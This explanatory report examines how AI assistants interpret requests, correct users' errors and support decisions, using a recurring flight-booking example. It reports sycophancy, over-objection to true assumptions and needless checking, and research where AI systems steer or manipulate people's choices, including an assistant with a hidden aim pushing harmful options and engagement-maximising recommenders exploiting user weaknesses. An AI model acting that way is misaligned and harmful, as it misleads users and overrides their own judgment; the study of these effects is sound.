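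The exact rates are uncertain because language models wrote, checked and graded the scenarios, with one human reviewer, and the two grading models agreed on only 82% of the critical items. But Cahyono counted an item as missing only if both graders found it absent, and every model did worse with the saved line.

A designer could also have the assistant store where a preference came from, recording "asked for short answers while writing a shopping list" instead of "prefers short answers". Ruth's request in March is a better candidate for permanent memory, because it was about future occasions and she said what it was for.

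### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

In *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026), Askell and Carlsmith ask Anthropic's AI models to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new arguments, so rewriting the content would be too liberal.

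OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new part, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what someone wants.

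The two companies' positions are close, but they emphasise different things:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a request | find the most plausible reading, including unstated goals and standards, and ask if it is genuinely ambiguous | understand the intention behind the words, using context and memories as evidence |
| Autonomy | voice any concerns, then respect the user's decisions about their own life | strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves |
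| Long-term interests | give weight to long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic | attend to the circumstances of the people affected |

Askell and Carlsmith come closest to the idea of a considered preference when they discuss dependence on the assistant. They accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation changes if they have said they want to improve. By this standard, the student with the essay should get different help depending on what the essay is for. The assistant must still guess what the student would endorse, and Askell and Carlsmith warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

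The guidance also treats asking too many questions as a fault, and lists needless checking during simple tasks as one way to be unhelpful. It doesn't say how confident a model should be before it acts. This leaves room to weigh the downsides in each case, which a single threshold for every task would not, but it also makes the guidance harder to test.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in September 2025 the company added a principle comparing an agent to a consultant with an agreed scope of work. The agent may do only what the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, including the costs, and should prefer actions it can reverse. Under that principle, an agent with permission to find a flight shouldn't assume it may also buy one. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance, which is relevant to users' long-term interests.

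These documents describe what the companies aim for. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to theirs. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec and that the company is exploring new training methods.

The guidance may also be least helpful in difficult cases, where users most need it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle a case like Ruth's.

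## How should an assistant respond to a user's mistake?

How an assistant should respond to a mistake depends on what would fix it. If a traveller types the wrong date, the assistant should ask them to confirm it, and if they misunderstand the fare rules, it should explain the relevant rule. A traveller who chooses a long layover because they enjoy layovers needs no correction, even if the choice looks odd.

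| What lies behind the request | What the traveller writes | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | "Out on 12 May, back on 2 May" | ask whether they meant 22 May |
| A false belief | "Take the $420 fare, since it includes a checked bag" | explain that it doesn't, and give the price with a bag |
| A faulty inference | "My last three flights were late, so this one should be on time" | accept the three delays, but explain that they don't make the next flight more punctual |
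| An unsuitable plan | "Land at 1.30 p.m., because the wedding is at 3" | point out that the drive takes two hours, and offer an earlier flight |
| An unusual preference | "Give me the 19-hour layover. I like airports" | book it |

An assistant helps the traveller get what they already want when it corrects a date, a belief, an inference or a plan, but "correcting" a preference changes what they want.

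The wording of a request often doesn't show whether the user has made a mistake, or which kind. A traveller who asks for a flight with a 19-hour layover without giving a reason may have misread the arrival date, believe that the airline pays for a hotel, or want a day in the city. The assistant can reply that the wait is 19 hours and the fare includes no hotel. This helps if the traveller is mistaken and does little harm if they want the day in the city.

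### Do people know when they are biased?

An assistant that suspects a bias could tell the user, but this helps only if the user can recognise it. *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* (Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues, 2025) tested 727 people on 11 classic biases, including anchoring and the decoy effect. Participants completed tasks that each induced one bias, then reported whether and how they thought it had influenced them. Their reports correlated with the actual influence at between 0.3 and 0.45, and many people were almost perfectly accurate. Correlations of that size still leave about 80% or more of the variation unexplained, so a user's account is useful evidence but can easily be wrong.

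Research on the bias blind spot, the tendency to see less bias in oneself than in others, is less encouraging. Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure it in *Bias Blind Spot* (2015). In one experiment, 178 people guessed the weights of household objects, saw someone else's guesses and could revise their own. People with a large blind spot moved 16% of the way towards the advice, compared with 22% for those with a small one. In another experiment, 297 people read either an unrelated article or one about the common error of blaming people's character for what their circumstances explain. Reading about the error reduced it, but had no detectable effect on people whose blind spot exceeded about 2.5 points on a scale that runs up to 6.

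Few people probably score that high. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments with 1,057 people for *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, and the average gap in the first was about half a point. They also doubt that the blind spot is mainly a failure of self-knowledge. In a typical study, participants read that people show a certain bias, then rate how strongly the average person shows it and how strongly they do themselves. Anyone who believes the description has to rate the average person as biased, but can't infer from it how biased they are themselves. Consistent with this, 74% of participants in the first experiment rated others above the midpoint of the scale, while only 50% rated themselves above it.

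Even so, the second experiment gives no reason to trust people who claim to be less biased than others. On five of the six biases tested, they did not do detectably better.

People may be better at noticing what influenced a decision they have just made than at rating their general tendencies. If so, an assistant should talk about the decision. For example, it could tell someone booking a flight, "The site compares this fare with $900, but the fare has been about $470 all month," which the traveller can check. If it said "You are prone to anchoring" instead, the traveller might reply that this is true of other people but not of them.

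### How do current models handle users' errors?

Models often correct a false claim when a user presents it alone, but let it pass when it is part of a task. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 false claims, both alone and inside a work request. Four of the models show the range of results:

| Model | Corrected the claim alone | Corrected it inside a task |
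|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 99% | 80% |

The work requests discouraged unsolicited comments, so part of the drop comes from following instructions. Chen and colleagues also used up to ten versions of each request, and the typical model let an error through within one to four attempts. Models may therefore do better on any single request than the table suggests. The drop doesn't seem to come from ignorance, since in the open model Qwen3.5-9B, internal measures of uncertainty about the false words were nearly the same whether or not the model corrected the claim.

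Suppose the traveller writes, "My fare includes a checked bag, so make me a packing list. Just the list, please." They probably don't want advice about their choice of shoes, but they would want to know that the fare doesn't include a bag, so an assistant that reads the instruction sensibly would add one line to tell them.

Users also challenge correct answers. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested this with a simulated user who repeatedly argued for a different answer to factual questions. GPT-5.4-mini finished with the correct answer 60% of the time by default, and 82% of the time with instructions to put accuracy before agreement and hold its position unless the user gave new evidence or a good reason.

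Pushback can also help, because the model's first answer may be wrong. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" If a is the model's accuracy beforehand, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, then pushback raises accuracy when:

a < c / (c + k)

One model, Qwen3-4B, initially answered 66% of questions correctly. When it could reply in full, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers and abandoned 14% of its right ones. Those rates put the break-even starting accuracy at about 76%, so the model's accuracy rose by 5.7 points. When Lee limited the reply to 96 tokens (a few sentences), the model corrected only 12% of its wrong answers and its accuracy didn't improve. With the full-reply rates, a model that started at 90% accuracy would lose about 8 points, because it would have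 more right answers to abandon.

Making a model resist its users can also make it resist good evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four leading models questions along with a suggested answer that contradicted their own. The model had got half of the questions wrong, and for those the suggestion was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 thus looks less sycophantic partly because it seldom changes its answer, regardless of who suggests another.

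Instructions against sycophancy made models less likely to accept users' correct claims as well as their wrong ones. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports a similar trade-off and found that the two behaviours rely on overlapping parts of the network. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which older models trained to resist users accepted only 27% to 47% of correct corrections. It also found that models trained to reason about the user's claim accepted far more of these corrections.

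An assistant can also overcorrect by challenging true assumptions. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) tested methods for catching false assumptions in questions. When Gemini 3 Flash checked assumptions about cancer without outside documents, it rejected 93% of the false ones but also 67% of the true ones. With web search and simpler questions, it rejected 94% of the false ones and 24% of the true ones.

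Most questions don't contain a false assumption, which makes unjustified objections more harmful. Wang and colleagues found false assumptions in about 13% of a sample of 100 real chat questions. If each question contained one assumption, the cancer rates would produce about 12 justified objections and 58 unjustified ones per 100 questions. The web-search rates would still produce 21 unjustified objections. False assumptions are probably more common in medicine, but an assistant shouldn't conclude that the user is wrong just because it can't confirm something. For example, if it can't check the baggage rules, it can say that its packing list assumes a checked bag.

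### Why agreement can strengthen confirmation bias

An assistant can mislead a user without saying anything false by choosing examples that fit what the user already thinks. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that this can happen even to a perfectly rational person who doesn't know how the assistant chose its examples.

Suppose someone sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and thinks it equally likely that the rule is "even numbers rising by two" or "any even numbers". The assistant offers 8, 10, 12 as another example. If ten times as many sequences fit the broader rule, a randomly chosen example is ten times as likely to be 8, 10, 12 under the narrow rule as under the broader one. The person's confidence in the narrow rule should rise to 91%, and a second such example should raise it to 99%. But if the person had already mentioned the narrow rule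 and the assistant picked examples to match, it would have offered 8, 10, 12 under either rule. The examples are no evidence for the narrow rule in that case, and the person's confidence should have stayed at 50%.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with a version of Wason's 2, 4, 6 task in which the rule was "any even numbers". They had 557 people discuss their guesses with GPT-5.1, which gave them further examples. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 in each of three rounds.

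| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |

People who used the default chatbot became slightly more confident, but hardly any of them found the rule. Random examples helped most, though about 70% of people who saw them still missed the rule, so many ended up unsure without knowing the answer. A chatbot told to praise participants did no worse than the default, with 11.8% finding the rule, which suggests that the choice of examples matters more than flattery. The task was abstract and little was at stake, so people may react differently when they discuss beliefs they care about.

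An assistant that looked for favourable reviews would poorly serve a traveller in the confirmation trap, who remembers an airline's bad trips as good ones. The assistant would do better to use all of last month's reviews, whatever the traveller thinks of the airline.

Agreement may also affect how people treat each other. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. According to Batista and Griffiths, those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet trusted the AI more. Batista and Griffiths also describe experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with an agreeable AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

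Such effects don't appear in every experiment. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard, with versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed in how readily they agreed. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, and neither this rate nor the average change in confidence differed significantly between versions. But confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the version that put accuracy first, compared with 4% for the default. The results may be weak because the default version already agreed with users on most questions, so making it more agreeable changed little.

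### What makes a correction work?

Facts can change even firmly held beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their specific reasons over three rounds lasting about eight minutes. The others talked to it about something unrelated. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more among those who discussed their theory in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. When the researchers followed up with participants from the first experiment after ten days and after two months, the effect hadn't faded significantly. It would still be large if everyone who didn't reply had returned to their original belief.

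To find out why this works, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed one feature of the conversation at a time. Their two experiments had 2,193 participants, and these are results from the first:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| AI told to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
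| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. People were still told their theory was false in that version, so contradiction without an explanation achieved little. Smaller differences could have gone unnoticed, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more. In the second experiment, a single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation.

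An assistant can therefore respond in one message with the evidence that bears on the user's own reason. It doesn't have to set out to persuade anyone or hold a long discussion. The traveller who expects a free bag needs the line from the fare rules more than a warning about hasty bookings.

Who delivers the facts seems to matter less. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations reduced these beliefs even when people perceived the AI as human. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, but those with low trust still changed theirs considerably.

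Corrections can also work soon after a false belief appears. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested 789 US adults in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Conversations with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with an unrelated chat or a fact sheet. The effects in the 2024 experiments were two to three times as large, perhaps because less evidence was available so soon after the assassination attempt, though the studies also differed in other ways. None of these experiments tested when to interrupt a task, but a correction to a booking has to come before the traveller pays.

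Tone has a clearer effect on how people feel about an assistant than on what they believe. Participants in Naveed and Fain's policy discussions gave the version that put accuracy first, which was instructed to be respectful, 3.7 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.5 for the most sycophantic version. They were also less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with the default. Naveed and Fain couldn't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the assistant expressed it. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) cites a study by Cox and colleagues in which polite chatbots were the most persuasive and caused the least anger, while direct ones drew negative reactions. Politeness is therefore worth having, as long as it doesn't replace the facts. Training an assistant on satisfaction ratings alone might remove its corrections along with its bluntness.

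### When the user knows something the assistant does not

People in the conspiracy experiments mostly held beliefs that could be checked against public evidence. But in an ordinary request, much of the relevant information is known only to the user, so a choice that looks biased may be sensible.

Suppose a traveller who usually buys non-refundable fares asks for a refundable one that costs $100 more. They cancel about 5% of their trips, so on a $420 fare the right to a refund is worth only about $21 on average. An assistant might conclude that loss aversion has led them to overpay. But they may also have a reason to expect a cancellation, such as a sick parent or a pending job offer. Suppose that, before the request, the assistant would have put the chance of such a reason at 15%:

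| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of choosing the refundable fare | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller has a private reason | 15% | 90% | 13.5% | 61% |
| No private reason, so the choice reflects loss aversion | 85% | 10% | 8.5% | 39% |

Private information is the more probable explanation, although it was unlikely at the start. Loss aversion explains the choice poorly because this traveller buys a refundable fare on only 10% of ordinary trips. If they did so on 80% of ordinary trips, the same calculation would give private information a probability of only 17%. When someone departs from their habits, there is therefore reason to suspect that they know something. Their regular choices are better evidence of a bias, although a habit of buying refundable fares could also reflect a taste for peace of mind, which the calculation leaves out.

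When a user pushes back, how far an assistant should defer also depends on whether the user has special knowledge of the question. Tests of sycophancy mostly use questions with public answers, on which the user has no special authority. If a traveller insists that the fare includes a bag, the assistant should trust the airline's rules unless the traveller offers stronger evidence. But the traveller is usually the best source available on whether their own meeting has moved to Thursday, so an assistant trained to resist both claims equally would be wrong about the meeting.

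The assistant can mention that the refundable fare costs $100 more than the kind the traveller usually buys, and book it if they still want it. It doesn't have to decide which explanation is right, because a traveller who hadn't noticed the difference can change their mind, and one with a sick parent can go ahead without giving a reason.

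## Which forms of decision support help, and when do they become manipulation?

Explaining a mistake helps most when the user has a false belief. But a traveller can know all the facts and still choose badly, because there are forty flights to compare or because the site lists the long layover first. An assistant could present the flights differently, teach the traveller a better way to choose, or recommend a flight. All three can help, though often less than early studies suggested. They depend on knowing how people make bad choices, and that knowledge is equally useful to a seller.

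### Nudges and defaults

A nudge steers people's choices by changing how options are presented, without removing options or changing incentives. The best-known kind is the default, the option people get if they do nothing.

In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects of nudges from 212 publications and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Critics replied that journals had mostly published studies in which nudges worked. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and got an average of 0.04. Their analysis of all the studies together was inconclusive about whether nudges have an average effect, but it found evidence against one for nudges that supply information or reminders. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults, the estimate was 0.12, with a plausible range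 of 0 to 0.43.

The correction for unpublished nudge studies depends on an assumption about what those studies found. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the model assumes the true effects follow a bell curve. About 91% of the published effects are positive, but a bell curve centred near zero would include about as many nudges that backfire as nudges that work. The model therefore treats the missing negative effects as results that researchers found but didn't publish. The data fit equally well if few nudges backfire, most do very little and some do a lot. By Replication Index's method, the positive effects average 0.37 after correction. That figure is little help to a designer choosing a new nudge, who doesn't know beforehand whether its effect will be positive. Data Colada argues that both the raw and the corrected averages are meaningless, because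 the studies have so little in common.

Government trials avoid much of this dispute because researchers can include the ones that failed. *RCTs to Scale*, by DellaVigna and Linos, covers 126 trials with 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest nudge units in the United States. On average, the nudges raised take-up of the encouraged behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. Selective publication explains about 70% of the gap. An extra 14 people in every thousand may justify rewording a letter, which costs almost nothing, but it gives little reason to expect that a reworded message will change what a particular traveller does.

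Even these figures can overstate the benefit. *Scaling Nudges* (2025), which analyses 123 trials with more than 20 million people, found smaller effects when researchers measured outcomes broadly, since a nudge towards one option can replace another good choice. Effects were also smaller among people with little initial motivation. An assistant that preselects direct flights should therefore check whether travellers have better trips, not just whether they book more direct flights.

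Defaults seem to be stronger than the nudges in the nudge-unit trials, which left out changes to defaults, as DellaVigna and Linos (2020) note in an earlier version of their paper. Columbia Business School describes a review of 58 studies in which defaults shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations, without a correction like the one above. If people would otherwise split evenly between two options, an effect of that size means roughly 64% take an option when it is the default and 36% when the other one is. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also treat defaults as an exception to their scepticism in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

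A strong effect on one choice may fade if later choices can undo it. *Smaller than We Thought?*, by Choi, Laibson and colleagues, examined nine US retirement plans that enrolled employees automatically or raised their contributions each year by default. Many employees opted out of the increases, left the company or withdrew the money. In the long run, automatic enrolment added 0.6% of income to savings, and automatic increases added 0.3%. The Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time* reports that, at one group of firms, the estimated gain from adding automatic increases fell from 1.8% of income to 0.3% once the researchers accounted for what employees actually did.

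*Emotion Beyond Bias* proposes that nudges work better for one-off decisions than for behaviour people have to repeat, such as taking medicine. Nobody has tested this directly, but it fits the savings results. If it is right, a default would have more effect on a flight booking, which the traveller is unlikely to revisit, than on Ruth's shopping, which she can resume any night.

### Teaching people to decide better

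A boost improves a person's own skill at deciding, for example by presenting risks as counts instead of percentages. Training aims for a more lasting improvement, and the main doubt is whether people use what they have learned without reminders.

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) had graduate business students play a detective game for 80 to 100 minutes. The game led players into confirmation bias, showed them their errors and gave them practice at looking for evidence against their theories. In an ordinary class, separate from the game, the students decided whether a motor-racing team should compete on a cold day. The case, modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, made racing look attractive, but anyone who compared two graphs could see that the engine would almost certainly fail.

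Of the 108 students who hadn't yet had the training, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. Training prevented about one bad decision for every seven or eight students, but most trained students still made the wrong choice. The students picked their own training dates, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, trained students scored higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers. The difference in decisions remained when Sellier and colleagues allowed for those scores, and also among the 50 students who trained within a day of the class, who had less reason to differ.

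AI can also work out what to teach. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (2022), Frederick Callaway and colleagues had people plan routes across a map of hidden rewards, paying a small fee to reveal each one. An algorithm calculated which rewards were worth looking at first. When the largest rewards lay at the end of the route, the best strategy was to inspect the possible destinations and plan backwards. A computer tutor gave people feedback on each reward they chose to reveal and made them wait after a poor choice. This worked better than conventional training, and the benefit carried over to a harder task. But the algorithm had to know how rewards were distributed on the map to calculate the best strategy, and nobody has that information when choosing a career.

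An assistant that only supplies answers can leave people less skilled. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey maths practice with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without one, but 17% lower in an exam where they had to work alone. A version that gave teacher-designed hints raised practice scores by 127% and largely prevented the drop in exam scores, though its users did no better in the exam than students who had practised without AI.

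Whether to nudge people or teach them depends on the problem. Riedmiller, Sutter and Tonke argue in *Designing Effective Interventions* that most interventions fail because they address the wrong problem, and suggest asking people whether they lack awareness, intention or the means to follow through. A traveller who books two flights a year probably wants a good booking more than a lesson in comparing fares, but someone who manages their own investments for decades has more to gain from being taught.

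### When a person and an AI do better together

Most assistants help by giving advice. People can follow it too readily, which researchers call over-reliance, or ignore it when it is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effects from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

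People and AI together did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one study that illustrates this, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake and identified birds in photographs, in both tasks with advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time.

| | Fake hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
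| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person with AI | 69% | 90% |
| At least one of them right, if their errors are unrelated | 88% | 95% |
| When only one was right, how often the pair gave that answer | 60% | 86% |
| The same, if they had always followed the better of the two | 69% | 61% |

The last three rows are calculated from the first three and show that advice creates value only if people can tell when to take it. People were very good at this with the birds, but with the reviews they would have done better to follow the AI every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when someone else is wrong about it.

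More recent AI systems have not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine studies of generative AI, and had collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The analysis only includes peer-reviewed papers, so the newest models are largely missing. If those models outperform people on more tasks, the loss from involving a person could grow.

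Results were better when people and AI divided the work. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found tentative evidence that combined results were also better when participants were told whether their answers were right. Most of the experiments gave no such feedback, so participants had no way to learn when to trust the AI. Both patterns come from comparisons between studies that also differed in other ways.

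These experiments mostly used tasks with a measurable standard of success. A choice between flights is different, because the assistant has to learn from the traveller what an hour of their time is worth to them. It therefore makes sense to divide the work, with the assistant finding the fares and adding up the journey times, and the traveller deciding whether 17 hours are worth $45. Letting the traveller check the addition too would help only if they were good at spotting the assistant's errors.

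### Making advice easier to question

Advice can anchor people, and one remedy is to have them commit to an answer first. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people, who chose ingredients to replace in order to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, while others had to decide first, wait, or ask for the suggestion. These obstacles reduced over-reliance on the AI, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The obstacles also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than people who don't.

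Committing first can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The technique therefore suits tasks where people tend to trust an AI too much. It would probably have made things worse for the hotel reviews, where people already followed the AI too rarely.

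An AI can also present the evidence without making a recommendation. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023 that an AI should give arguments for and against each option a person is considering. Thao Le and colleagues tested a version of this in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). People made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than when it recommended an answer, although they were slightly more likely to reject good advice.

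Presenting arguments on both sides can also make a weak case look as strong as a good one. Chenglei Si and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to check factual claims. People who saw a model explain both why a claim might be true and why it might be false were less likely to accept the model's mistakes, but they were no more accurate overall than people using a search engine. An assistant comparing two flights can avoid false balance by saying how much each point matters, for example that one flight saves $45 but adds 17 hours of waiting.

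Explanations alone are an unreliable safeguard. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they made no significant difference, while the 2026 one found that people gained more from an AI's help when it explained its answers. Both results fit a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. This improves people's results when the AI is usually right, but doesn't help them notice when it is wrong.

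### Knowing a bias makes it possible to exploit it

Suppose an assistant learns that a traveller gives too much attention to crossed-out prices. It can use this knowledge to remove the crossed-out price from its summary, or to add one to the fare it is trying to sell.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that it is riskier for an AI system to learn about people's errors than about their preferences. A system that has learned only what someone wants must offer them something of value to influence them, while one that has learned only their weaknesses can influence them without giving anything in return.

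They illustrate the argument with a simulated video service that picks one of 1,000 videos a day and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video has features that users may enjoy, such as its genre, and tricks that keep them watching, such as cliff-hangers. If *a* measures how far the video is from the user's preferences and *b* how far its tricks are from the ones that work on this user, both as squared distances, then:

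chance of watching to the end = exp(−*a* − *b*)

value to the user of watching = 10 − 100*a*

The value is measured against whatever else the user could have been doing. Only the preferences affect it, but the tricks affect the chance of watching just as much. Consider two made-up videos:

| | *a* | *b* | Chance of watching | Value if watched | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly enjoyable, with effective tricks | 0.13 | 0.13 | 77% | −3 | −2.3 |
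| Very enjoyable, with ineffective tricks | 0.04 | 0.74 | 46% | +6 | +2.8 |

A service designed to keep people watching will pick the first video, and one designed to please them will pick the second. In the simulation, when the service had complete information about its users and chose videos to keep them watching, they finished 77% of the videos and lost 2.4 points a day on average. When it chose the videos they would most enjoy, they finished about 46% and gained about 3 points.

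Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a system should learn people's values directly, without first modelling their biases. Their simulation gives only limited support for this. The service that started with users' preferences but no model of their biases did less harm at first. It then learned their weaknesses from what they watched, and its results became as bad as the other services'. The lasting difference came from whether a service was trying to hold users' attention or give them something they valued.

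An assistant that doesn't model its users' biases will also help them act on their mistaken judgments. A reasonable compromise is to ask people about their goals where possible, and to use what the assistant knows about their errors only to decide which facts to show them.

Experiments confirm that an algorithm can steer people's choices without being given a theory of bias. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan trained a neural network to imitate people's choices, then trained a second system to manipulate that network and tested it on new participants. In one game, people repeatedly chose between two boxes. The system controlled when each reward was available but had to give both boxes the same number overall, and it got people to choose its target box about 70% of the time. In another game, people had to press a button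 for some symbols and not for others, and the system ordered the symbols so that people made about 25% more mistakes. A detailed model of human behaviour such as Centaur could take the place of the imitation network.

Conversation can also steer people's decisions. Sahand Sabour and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss financial and emotional decisions with an AI. In the financial decisions, 36% of those who talked to a neutral assistant moved towards a harmful option, compared with 62% of those whose assistant had a hidden aim of promoting it. Also giving the assistant a list of psychological tactics didn't increase the effect (60%). Giving a capable language model a bad goal may therefore be more dangerous than giving it an explicit list of human weaknesses.

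An AI can also worsen a bias by accident. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) describes a study in which people judged 53% of faces that were half happy and half sad to be sad. An AI trained on those judgements called 65% sad. People who then received its advice called 61% sad, while people who got advice from other people showed no such shift.

### Three tests for manipulation

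Scholars have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Others focus on whether the person would accept the influence if they understood it, or on who benefits.

Suppose an assistant believes, with good reason, that a traveller underestimates how tiring a 19-hour layover will be. It could preselect the $465 alternative and label it "selected because you disliked your last long layover". It could warn, "Picture yourself on a metal bench at 3 a.m. with nine hours to go." Or it could move the $420 flight with the layover far down the list without telling the traveller.

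| Test | Labelled default | Vivid warning | Hidden reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the traveller see the influence? | yes | yes, though perhaps not how much it moves them | no |
| Would they endorse it? | probably, if it is easy to change | yes, if the picture is accurate | doubtful, even if they like the flight |
| Whose interest does it serve? | the traveller's | the traveller's | the traveller's, but they can't check |

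The philosopher Luc Bovens argued in 2009 that nudges should be open enough for people to "unmask the manipulation if they wish to do so", but suspected that they work best when people are unaware of them. For defaults, that suspicion seems to be wrong. In *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) combined 117 effects from 23 publications and found that telling people about a nudge didn't weaken it. Telling them even seemed to strengthen the effect on behaviour, but not in the few studies that also had a group with no nudge. About 88% of the effects came from defaults, so other kinds of nudge may behave differently, and only two of the studies took place in the field.

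An honest assistant therefore loses little by labelling its defaults, but the same result means a label may not protect users much from a bad default. If the assistant earned a commission on the $465 flight, a traveller who read "we earn more on this flight" might keep it anyway, and the default would pass the first test but fail the third.

The vivid warning is harder to judge, because it appeals to emotion but may give a more accurate idea of the layover than the number 19 does. The test is whether it moves the traveller's expectations towards the facts, which it does if most people sleep badly in that terminal. But if the terminal has a quiet hotel, the warning misleads even though nothing in it is strictly false. An equally vivid description of a plane crash would almost always mislead, because it makes a tiny risk feel likely.

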